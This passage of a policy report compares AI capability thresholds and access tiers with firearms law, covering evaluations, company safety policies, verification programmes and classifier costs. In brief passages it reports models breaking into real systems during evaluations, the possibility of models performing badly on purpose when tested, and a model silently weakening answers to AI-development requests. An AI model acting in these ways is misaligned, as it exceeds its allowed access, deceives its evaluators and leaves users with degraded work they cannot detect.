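In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind in a real laboratory, where 153 novices attempted tasks that modelled producing a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so the help could have been large or nonexistent.

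Anthropic had found a much bigger effect earlier that year in a written exercise. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The small groups and the different models used in the two trials may explain the difference, but it's also plausible that AI helped more with planning than with handling cells. Whether a law covering any model that "doubles a novice's chance of success" applied to a particular model could therefore depend on which part of the project the testers chose.

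The Active Site trial also took a whole summer, and the models it tested are now well out of date. A regulator who waited for a laboratory study of each new model would often get the results after that model's successor had appeared.

### How a cyber evaluation works

Cyber evaluations are faster because computers can run and grade most of them. Testers place the model in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be sealed off from the outside, and give it hacking tools and a target. In a simple exercise, the target contains a hidden piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking in. A harder exercise might require the model to cross a simulated company network or write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The testers repeat the exercise and record how often the model succeeds, how long it takes and how much help it needs. They can also vary the information they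 give it, since finding a flaw is easier with the program's source code.

OpenAI's 2026 evaluation of its Astra model shows how such tests lead to a decision. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its testers combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments. By the time the company released the model on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI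 model to do so.

Good tests are becoming expensive. A specialist quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) warned that if every model scores 95 percent on a test, the developers may have trained on it. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive said that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

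The tests can also cause the harm they are meant to predict. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in 2026, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An ATF examiner who test-fires a rifle doesn't face this risk, because the rifle can't leave the test range on its own.

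### The thresholds companies use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities and commits the company to stronger precautions when a model reaches them. The table summarizes the main thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its policy.

| Area | Anthropic (version 3.3, May 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
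|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Separate thresholds for known kinds of weapon and for novel ones | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
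| Cyberattacks | Tracked as a risk, with no formal threshold as of version 2.2 (2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations through automation. Critical: the level Astra reached | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018–2024 | High: like giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress; a separate threshold covers automating a research team's work at similar cost |

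OpenAI compares the novice's performance with what the tools of 2021 would allow, so the threshold stays fixed. If testers instead compared each new model with everything else on the market, every company could point out that a rival's product already offered similar help, and models could become steadily more dangerous without any of them crossing the threshold.

Much of the remaining language would be hard to apply in court. Judges would have to decide how many systems count as "many", how much protection counts as "hardened", and how much help counts as "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High cyber threshold for being vague and for depending on automation, since a model might make human hackers vastly more effective well before it could replace them.

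The companies also tend to act when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, about four weeks before announcing that it had. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Doubt can justify adding safeguards, but it is a poor basis for a conviction, because a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant's weapon is a machine gun. An AI statute would have to settle who must prove what, and could set a lower standard of proof for requiring safeguards than for a prison sentence.

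Lawmakers can avoid writing thresholds by making companies follow their own. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for that law, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The people who know the models best then supply the technical detail, but they can also change it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then clarified one threshold in April and revised another in May. OpenAI announced its rewrite just as its models were reaching the highest levels in the old version. Both companies may have had good reasons (most of OpenAI's text dated from 2023, for example), but Congress wouldn't let a gun manufacturer revise the legal definition of a machine gun.

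### A threshold that nobody outside can read

The US government began to set its own capability threshold in June 2026, when *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. A model above the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The process measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

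Several departments jointly build the benchmark, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American code-breaking and electronic spying, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the director both set the standard and judge models by it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It recommends independent assessments by federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the AI developers they would examine.

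Officials finished the wider framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

Regulators can have good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train their models on published questions, and a good cyber test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The threshold can still be public, just as police publish the alcohol limit for drivers without announcing where they will set up checkpoints. De Mooy notes that export-control rules for encryption have long worked this way. The government published the key length at which the rules applied but kept its assessment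 methods classified. She suggests a similar public list of the cyber abilities that would trigger a review.

Without a published threshold, a developer can't tell during training whether its model will be covered and has to ask the government. A startup that believes officials treated a larger rival more leniently can't compare the two cases. Researchers can't check whether the threshold corresponds to danger, and Congress can't tell whether officials moved it to favor a company. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet were not entirely clear (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026).

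Because the order's framework is formally voluntary, the secrecy is legally tolerable, though it may still be bad policy. A criminal statute has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, so a classified score couldn't serve as the AI version of the trigger test. It would also be an awkward basis for a civil duty. The America First Policy Institute proposes that developers disclose any system that reaches the benchmark's state-of-the-art level, at any stage of development. A company outside the program would have no way to find out when that duty began.

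Officials can also publish some tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark made with a government partner to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A public test lets outsiders see what officials think is dangerous, but it will probably stop being useful sooner than a secret one, because developers will train on it.

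### Tests can understate ability

Unlike a gun, a model might perform badly on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. More often, testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought these omissions probably hadn't hidden much capability, but an attacker with months to experiment may find something that a testing team missed in a week.

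Firearms law partly addresses latent capabilities, since it counts a gun that someone can readily restore to automatic fire as a machine gun. An AI rule could likewise count any ability that a competent team could bring out with a stated budget, such as $100,000 and one month of work. Testers would have to remove the model's safety training, give it tools and allow it many attempts. Regulators could also require new tests when someone finds a better technique for bringing out abilities.

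A safety margin would also help, but it is hard to decide how large it should be. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests that would give warning while reaching a dangerous level still required at least six times as much effective compute. The company later conceded that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. A cautious regulator would therefore put some harmless models in the restricted tier by mistake. Such mistakes are worth accepting when the risk is mass-casualty weapons, but probably not when it is minor fraud.

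### One model holds harmless and dangerous abilities together

An AI model can have many more harmless uses than a machine gun. The model that can find a flaw in a power company's software may also draft the company's letters, so a rule that restricts the whole model blocks much of that harmless use too.

For hosted models, the threshold should apply to the capabilities a user can actually get. The EU similarly grades hydrogen peroxide by the concentration of the product on sale rather than the strongest solution a factory could make. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same weights but could belong in different tiers. Regulators would need to test each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The first test shows what a thief could do with the weights and should determine how well the company has to guard them. The second shows what the public can access and should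 determine who may use the service.

Relying on tests of a model with its safeguards in place works only as well as the safeguards do. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so for those models the law has to use the results of tests without safeguards. No test can separate the defensive and offensive uses of a dual-use skill such as finding software flaws.

### AI has no break like the one nuclear weapons have

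AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, since having even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat a state. AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves, so there is no natural point at which a state could say that a model has become a weapon. The article lists aircraft carriers, electricity and machine guns as other technologies without a sharp threshold.

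The last example is evidence against extending the argument to tiers in general. No sharp break like the one between nuclear and conventional weapons separates machine guns from other guns, yet American law has restricted them since 1934. Barrel length is continuous, but a rifle with a 15.9-inch barrel needs federal registration and one with a 16-inch barrel does not. Rate of fire is also continuous, and Congress divided it indirectly through the trigger test. These lines are somewhat arbitrary, but a rule can be useful even when the boundary is blurry. If danger rises gradually, there is reason to have several tiers instead of a single ban.

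AI Frontiers mainly criticizes international controls modelled on the nuclear treaties, and its case against those is stronger. It points out that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium, and chips are a weak substitute because people smuggle them and software becomes more efficient. The article favors building on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell each new drug, so its preferred model includes a strict form of licensing.

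Gradual progress can also produce a fairly sudden change in what people can do. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time finishes the whole attack about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it finishes 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. The ability still rises smoothly, but a threshold based on finished attacks would separate models that usually fail from models that usually succeed. That distinction is more meaningful than a difference of a tenth of an inch in barrel length.

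The main difficulty with setting a threshold on a continuous scale is that AI models move up the scale every few months. A rifle with a 16-inch barrel, by contrast, is about as dangerous now as it was when Congress chose that length, and most rifles will stay in the tier where the law put them. If the AI threshold stays fixed, nearly every new model will eventually be above it, including ones that people can download. If regulators raise it to keep the restricted tier small, they will release abilities that they recently considered too dangerous for the public. They could defend raising it if software makers have fixed the flaws that older models can find, or if laboratories have better defenses against a known virus, but not just because other developers' models have caught up.

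## The access tiers AI companies already run

AI companies began sorting users into access tiers before anyone had settled where a capability threshold should be. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer the public models with strong safeguards, and lift some of those safeguards for users vetted through a verification programme. Both programmes started with cybersecurity. They are the nearest thing AI has to weapons licensing, although private companies write the rules and decide who gets access.

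### One model, two sets of safeguards

In early April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of security teams and suppliers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excelled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Nobody else could use the model, even for harmless tasks such as writing a letter, so Anthropic at first restricted the whole model, as Congress did with new machine guns in 1986.

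On 9 June Anthropic replaced that restriction with two levels of access. It released its next model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers covering risky subjects, and to Glasswing members as Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, called the split reasonable while security teams were still preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

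The arrangement has lasted through two upgrades, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned from the June suspension with an extra classifier.

Fable and Mythos also cost the same, currently $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, so price doesn't limit access to the restricted tier the way it limits access to old machine guns. Most customers would gain little from moving to Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The gap was larger on one coding benchmark in September, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent.

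### What happens to a flagged request

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus line answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests currently go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable in biology and chemistry, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but requests to Opus 5 for exploits also trigger a fallback. The substitute therefore only has to be weak in the subject that triggered the classifier.

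The boundary for cybersecurity has moved since June. The first classifiers covered exploits and the other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that ordinary users could now use Fable to search for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Fable also hands over requests for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and for scanning compiled programs for flaws.

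Anthropic started with a much wider block in biology, deliberately covering nearly all queries. Before the June launch, it had tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates for gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this without specific training. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose the wide block because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Its example of dual-use research is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

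An August update let through most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by knowingly blocking some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless.

Another classifier screens for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it worries that someone could copy Fable's abilities into another model and release that model without safeguards.

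The most contentious limit applied to people building advanced AI. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic estimated that the limit affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), and soon apologised and made it visible. The secrecy was worse than the restriction, since a researcher who gets a bad answer without a warning may trust it. The Batch objected even to the visible version, because it restricts customers who might compete with Anthropic. Unlike ATF, which doesn't sell guns, an AI company that sets access tiers can have a commercial interest in where they fall.

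Anthropic also retains requests to Fable and Mythos, and the models' answers, for 30 days by default. It uses these records to spot attacks spread over many requests, promises not to train models on them, and logs each time an employee looks at them. A gun dealer learns far less, because the dealer records the sale but never sees what the buyer does with the gun.

Business customers disliked the rule, so Anthropic has developed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records on computers the customer controls. Automated monitoring continues, but the customer's staff carry out any human review by default. This arrangement protects trade secrets, although it seems a weaker check on a company whose managers are misusing the model. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without retention.

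### Three tiers for security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally covered only its Opus and Sonnet models and had one level of access. Under the July 2026 rules, set out in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, vetted users could get permission for dual-use work such as exploiting a flaw, but nobody could get permission through the programme for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Ordinary requests were open to everyone, so the rules amounted to the same open, licensed and forbidden classes as weapons law.

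In October Anthropic added Mythos and divided the licensed class into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Typical permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
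| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

The first step up in access is quite easy. An independent researcher with a paid subscription provides a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, describes their security work, and accepts the terms. If Anthropic approves, they can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. In April, the company had limited a weaker model to hand-picked institutions.

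Red Team Access requires more proof. An established testing firm can qualify with one independent credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and either a redacted sample of recent work or a client reference. A company's in-house attack team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. This resembles the British rule that deer stalkers must show they have a landowner's permission to shoot on the land.

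Anthropic and the US government together review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants must identify activities that they can't carry out in the Red Team tier. Under EU rules, authorities similarly consider whether a weaker product would meet the needs of a private buyer of explosives precursors. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, since most people who defend a grid don't need to practise attacking it.

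Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate permission for each service. In the most common arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client a finished report. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model directly. Without these limits, an approved firm could resell access to people Anthropic hasn't vetted.

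### Programmes for biology

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed in partnership with the US government. It gives approved researchers access to Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional research, while the cybersecurity safeguards stay on. When Anthropic announced the first participants in August, other professional biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. By November, Anthropic said it had recently expanded both verification programmes.

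Google DeepMind has also used an application process for a biology model, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. In November 2024 it began letting academics apply for the model's weights on non-commercial terms, and it could turn anyone down. These restrictions probably reflect commercial interests more than fear of weapons. Access was also harder to reverse than under Anthropic's licence, because each approved academic received a copy of the weights.

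### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its scheme two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, which OpenAI published on 5 February 2026, described a pilot that would use identity and trust to decide who could use its GPT-5.3-Codex model for potentially high-risk security work. The paper gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request.

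The pilot created roughly three levels. Ordinary users got a model that refused clearly malicious requests, while classifiers monitored for suspicious activity. Users with trusted access met fewer obstacles. Security teams that needed even more capable or permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The usage policies applied to everyone, and OpenAI prohibited even trusted users from activities such as stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorisation.

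By 16 April OpenAI had adopted the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to sign up. Most were large banks, such as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, or technology and security companies, such as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so government testers could examine its abilities and safeguards.

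Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. OpenAI has apparently kept a separate line of cyber models, since Anthropic's November benchmark results include one called GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI favoured defenders partly because it expected many developers, including publishers of open-weight models, to offer strong cyber abilities soon. On that view, a restricted tier is useful if it gives defenders a few months to fix flaws, even if attackers eventually get similar tools. Gun licensing has no such deadline, because a machine gun is just as dangerous after people have had time to prepare for it.

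### How the vetting compares with a weapons licence

In Anthropic's programme, one administrator applies for an organisation. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, and the administrator then decides which colleagues get access. On a Team subscription, approval covers every user. Under explosives law and the select agent programme, the government approves organisations too, but it also checks each person who will handle the material. For the two higher cyber tiers, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it runs its own background checks, so a malicious insider faces less outside scrutiny there than at a company that handles explosives.

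Some of the other security conditions are stricter than anything a gun owner faces. Organisations in the two higher tiers must restrict outgoing network traffic, use phishing-resistant logins and have staff work on devices the organisation controls. These rules serve the same purpose as a locked explosives store, because a thief with a stolen account would have the same abilities as the licensed user.

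The biggest difference from weapons law is in the applicant's rights. ATF must issue an explosives permit to anyone who meets the statutory conditions. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and hold a hearing on request, and the applicant can then go to federal court. Anthropic makes no such promise, and matching its list of evidence doesn't guarantee approval. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed broader grounds for turning an organisation away, including the laws of the country where it operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access.

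Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might repurpose the model's abilities. Government attack teams can still apply for Red Team Access. American gun law is more lenient towards government, exempting federal and state bodies from the machine gun ban.

A refused applicant has little recourse. In July Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The current rules mention no appeal but let applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a document much more than a firm that thinks Anthropic misjudged its business, because Anthropic also makes the second decision. Such a firm can try OpenAI, while people refused by a government licensing office usually have no such alternative.

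Anthropic may also review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can do this remotely, while police who revoke a gun licence still have to collect the gun. If an organisation using the API has more people in the Red Team or Specialized tier than its limit allows, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until the number comes down.

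The main advantages of private licensing are speed and flexibility. Anthropic changed its rules at least twice in October, which a legislature could hardly match. But a security firm can build its business on Mythos and then lose access without a hearing. That was easier to defend when the programme was an experiment with a few partners than it is now that professionals may need access to do their jobs.

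### What the false alarms cost

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Malicious users are probably much rarer than that, so most flagged sessions are probably harmless. Suppose a service has a million sessions, ten of them malicious, and its classifiers flag 5 percent, or 50,000. Even if the classifiers catch all ten malicious sessions, the other 49,990 are harmless, which is 99.98 percent of those flagged.

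Anthropic has since reduced the number of interventions. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests, and users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session after the September update. If each subject had accounted for half of the original 5 percent, and the cuts applied everywhere, the rate would now be about 1.375 percent, or 13,750 flagged sessions in a million. At least 99.93 percent of those would be harmless. For at least 1 percent of flagged sessions to be malicious, the classifiers would have to flag no more than 1,000 sessions in a million.

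However, catching a harmless session is not always a classifier error. Anthropic designed the classifier to catch dual-use requests regardless of who sends them, including a hired tester's request that Fable write an exploit. Anthropic counts a catch as a false positive only if the request falls outside the blocked subjects. A more accurate classifier therefore helps a patient asking about a blood test, but the tester needs the verification programme. Part of the 60 percent cut also came from Anthropic changing its rules to let everyone look for flaws.

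Whether the safeguards are worthwhile depends on how much each false alarm costs. If getting an answer from Opus costs a harmless user $1 in lost quality, the 49,990 false alarms in the first example cost about $5,000 for each malicious session caught, which is a low price for protection against a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. If each false alarm costs a professional $100 in lost work, the cost rises to about $500,000 per malicious session caught, which would still be worth paying to prevent a pandemic but not a minor fraud. These figures are invented, and they assume that an attacker who gets a weaker answer can't use another company's model instead.

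The burden also varies widely by type of work, which the average doesn't show. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Opus models ready to take over (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Opus had to help on 23 of 267 tasks in one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on 195 of 262 in another, SRE Bench. When Vals AI counted those tasks as failures, Fable's score on SRE Bench fell from 22.9 to 10.7 percent. A security engineer could see notices all day that a lawyer might not see in months of using Fable.

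Security workers had complained even before Fable came out. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code about a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Claude Code. The classifiers that Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.7 in April blocked the question. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). If enough legitimate users move to a less guarded model, Anthropic's restrictions protect fewer people than the flag rate suggests.

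Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable 5 was meant to make the model safer, but it also made it harder for outsiders to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept copies of the secret questions.

### The same weights in every tier

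When Anthropic lifts a safeguard, it lifts it for one subject and one set of users. Approval for security work doesn't open up biology, and approval for biology doesn't open up security work:

| User | Everyday coding | Writing exploits | Professional virology or molecular design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Fable 5.2 customer | Yes | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Defense Access | Yes | Needs a higher tier | Biology safeguards stay on |
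| Red Team Access | Yes | Yes, for authorised work | Biology safeguards stay on |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Yes | Cyber safeguards stay on | Yes |

Anthropic's tiers therefore depend on what the model is used for and who is using it, while the model stays the same. In weapons law, a hunting rifle and a machine gun are different objects, and a person cleared for a machine gun still has to acquire one. OpenAI's separately named cyber models may differ more from its public ones, but they too stay on computers that the company controls.

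Only software and company staff separate one tier from the next, so a company can adjust a tier easily. When Anthropic decided in September that the public could safely use Fable to look for software flaws, it changed the safeguards, and millions of people could use that ability without filing a form. Congress would have to change a statute to move short-barreled rifles into the ordinary tier. The weakness of separating tiers this way is that a thief who copied Fable's weights would have everything that Mythos can do, whereas a burglar who steals a hunting rifle doesn't get a machine gun with it.

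## Who decides on access, and by what legal authority

A company can restrict its own model because it controls the computers, but a government needs a legal power to do so. The power it uses tends to shape the rule, even if the result isn't an obvious way to keep people safe. In 1934 Congress wanted machine guns and silencers to be rare but doubted that it could ban them, so it taxed them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two AI models, so its rule depended on whether someone was a foreigner.

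### A register that rested on a tax

The US federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it. It can tax and regulate commerce between the states, but it has no general power to ban dangerous things. The Supreme Court read the commerce power narrowly in the early 1930s, so Congress based the National Firearms Act on the taxing power. An Illinois dealer named Sonzinsky, convicted of not paying the act's annual tax on dealers, argued that the tax was really a penalty meant to suppress the trade. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Court upheld the tax because it raised some money and judges would not look into Congress's motives. On the same theory, the act's application, fingerprinting and registration requirements were lawful as ways of collecting the tax.

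An early version of the 2025 budget bill would have taken silencers out of the act altogether. The Senate's rules for budget bills got in the way, so Congress instead cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and "any other weapons", and left the registration rules alone. Gun groups, manufacturers and a Texas gun owner sued on 4 July 2025, the day the president signed the bill, and 15 states joined them. On 5 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, ruled for them. Judge James Wesley Hendrix reasoned roughly as follows:

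1. Congress wrote the registration rules to help collect a tax.
2. The tax on making or transferring these four classes is now zero, so it raises nothing.
3. The taxing power therefore can't support the rules for those classes.
4. The commerce power can't support them either, because Congress never invoked it. The Gun Control Act refers to interstate commerce, while the National Firearms Act applies equally to a gun that someone makes at home or sells to a neighbor.

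Step 4 seems the most open to attack. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that a law's validity doesn't depend on which power Congress recites, and in 2012 it upheld the health insurance mandate as a tax although Congress had called it a penalty. An appeals court might have asked only whether Congress *could* regulate the trade in silencers, which is a large national market. A smaller problem with step 2 is that under the act, businesses that make or sell silencers still pay an annual tax of $500 or $1,000, which the plaintiffs didn't challenge.

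Hendrix did not decide whether registration also violates the Second Amendment. Judge Bibas had upheld it for silencers in *Berger* because it burdens gun owners very little. Both rulings can be right, because a rule that violates nobody's rights is still invalid if the government had no power to make it.

The injunction covered only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, because the Supreme Court had held in 2025 that federal judges can't issue orders protecting everyone in the country. It didn't apply to machine guns or destructive devices. Congress kept the $200 tax on both, and the 1986 ban on new civilian machine guns is in a separate statute.

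### How the executive extended the ruling

The Justice Department did not appeal. Richer (2026) reported in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* that on 9 October the department stopped enforcing the rules against anyone. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told Richer that a nationwide policy was the fairest way to avoid a patchwork. John Feinblatt of the gun-control group Everytown accused Cekada of picking which gun laws to enforce. A group of senators had already objected in *Letter to AG Blanche Regarding Defense of National Firearms Act* (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026) that the department had not sought an emergency stay. In August, according to Diaz, the department was still defending the act in cases in Missouri and Kentucky.

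A Texan who wants a silencer now fills in the ordinary dealer's form and passes a background check. Buyers in about 15 states must still go through the federal approval process because their state laws require it. The new policy also covers a Gun Control Act rule that the court left in force, which requires dealers to get the attorney general's authorization to sell short-barreled rifles. ATF's approval under the 1934 act used to provide that authorization. In a letter reproduced in the manufacturer SilencerCo's *NO APPEAL. THE RULING STANDS*, ATF says it won't enforce the rule until it has written a replacement.

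Buyers who skip registration take a legal risk. ATF warned that enforcement could resume if Congress imposed a new tax, a court overturned the injunction or the department changed its position. Unregistered weapons would then be contraband, and possessing one could bring up to ten years in prison. Owners could register them only if the attorney general declared an amnesty. ATF still accepts voluntary registrations, so a cautious buyer has a good reason to file the old form.

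Congress could fairly easily avoid the constitutional problem in an AI law by stating in the text that it is relying on its power over interstate commerce, since companies sell access to hosted models across state lines. Better drafting would only partly solve the problem raised in October, when officials moved four classes of weapon most of the way to the ordinary tier without a vote in Congress, by deciding not to enforce the law. With AI in 2026, officials used executive power in the other direction, to create restrictions that Congress had never voted on.

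### The order of 2 June

President Trump's June order followed Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how a powerful model would be released. Once the NSA director decides that a model is a covered frontier model, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners, who get the model before everyone else. Latham & Watkins noted that the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public waits for both stages.

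Participation is voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, which Ropes & Gray (2026) took as a sign of commitment to working with industry. But the disclaimer covers only what "this section" of the order authorizes, so officials can still use powers that other laws give them. An order couldn't have created a licensing duty by itself, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court ruled after President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike.

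The administration presented the order as a way to protect networks and keep America's lead in AI, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasizes defending government systems and critical infrastructure. Trusted access could help because organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might receive covered models to look for flaws in their own software. The order also told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions rely on existing laws against hacking and fraud, so they restrict what people do with a model without limiting who can access it.

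Levi and colleagues found no penalty in the order for developers who don't participate. They expected that these companies might still be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or early access to other firms' models, and that the framework could become the basis for stricter oversight.

### The directive of 12 June

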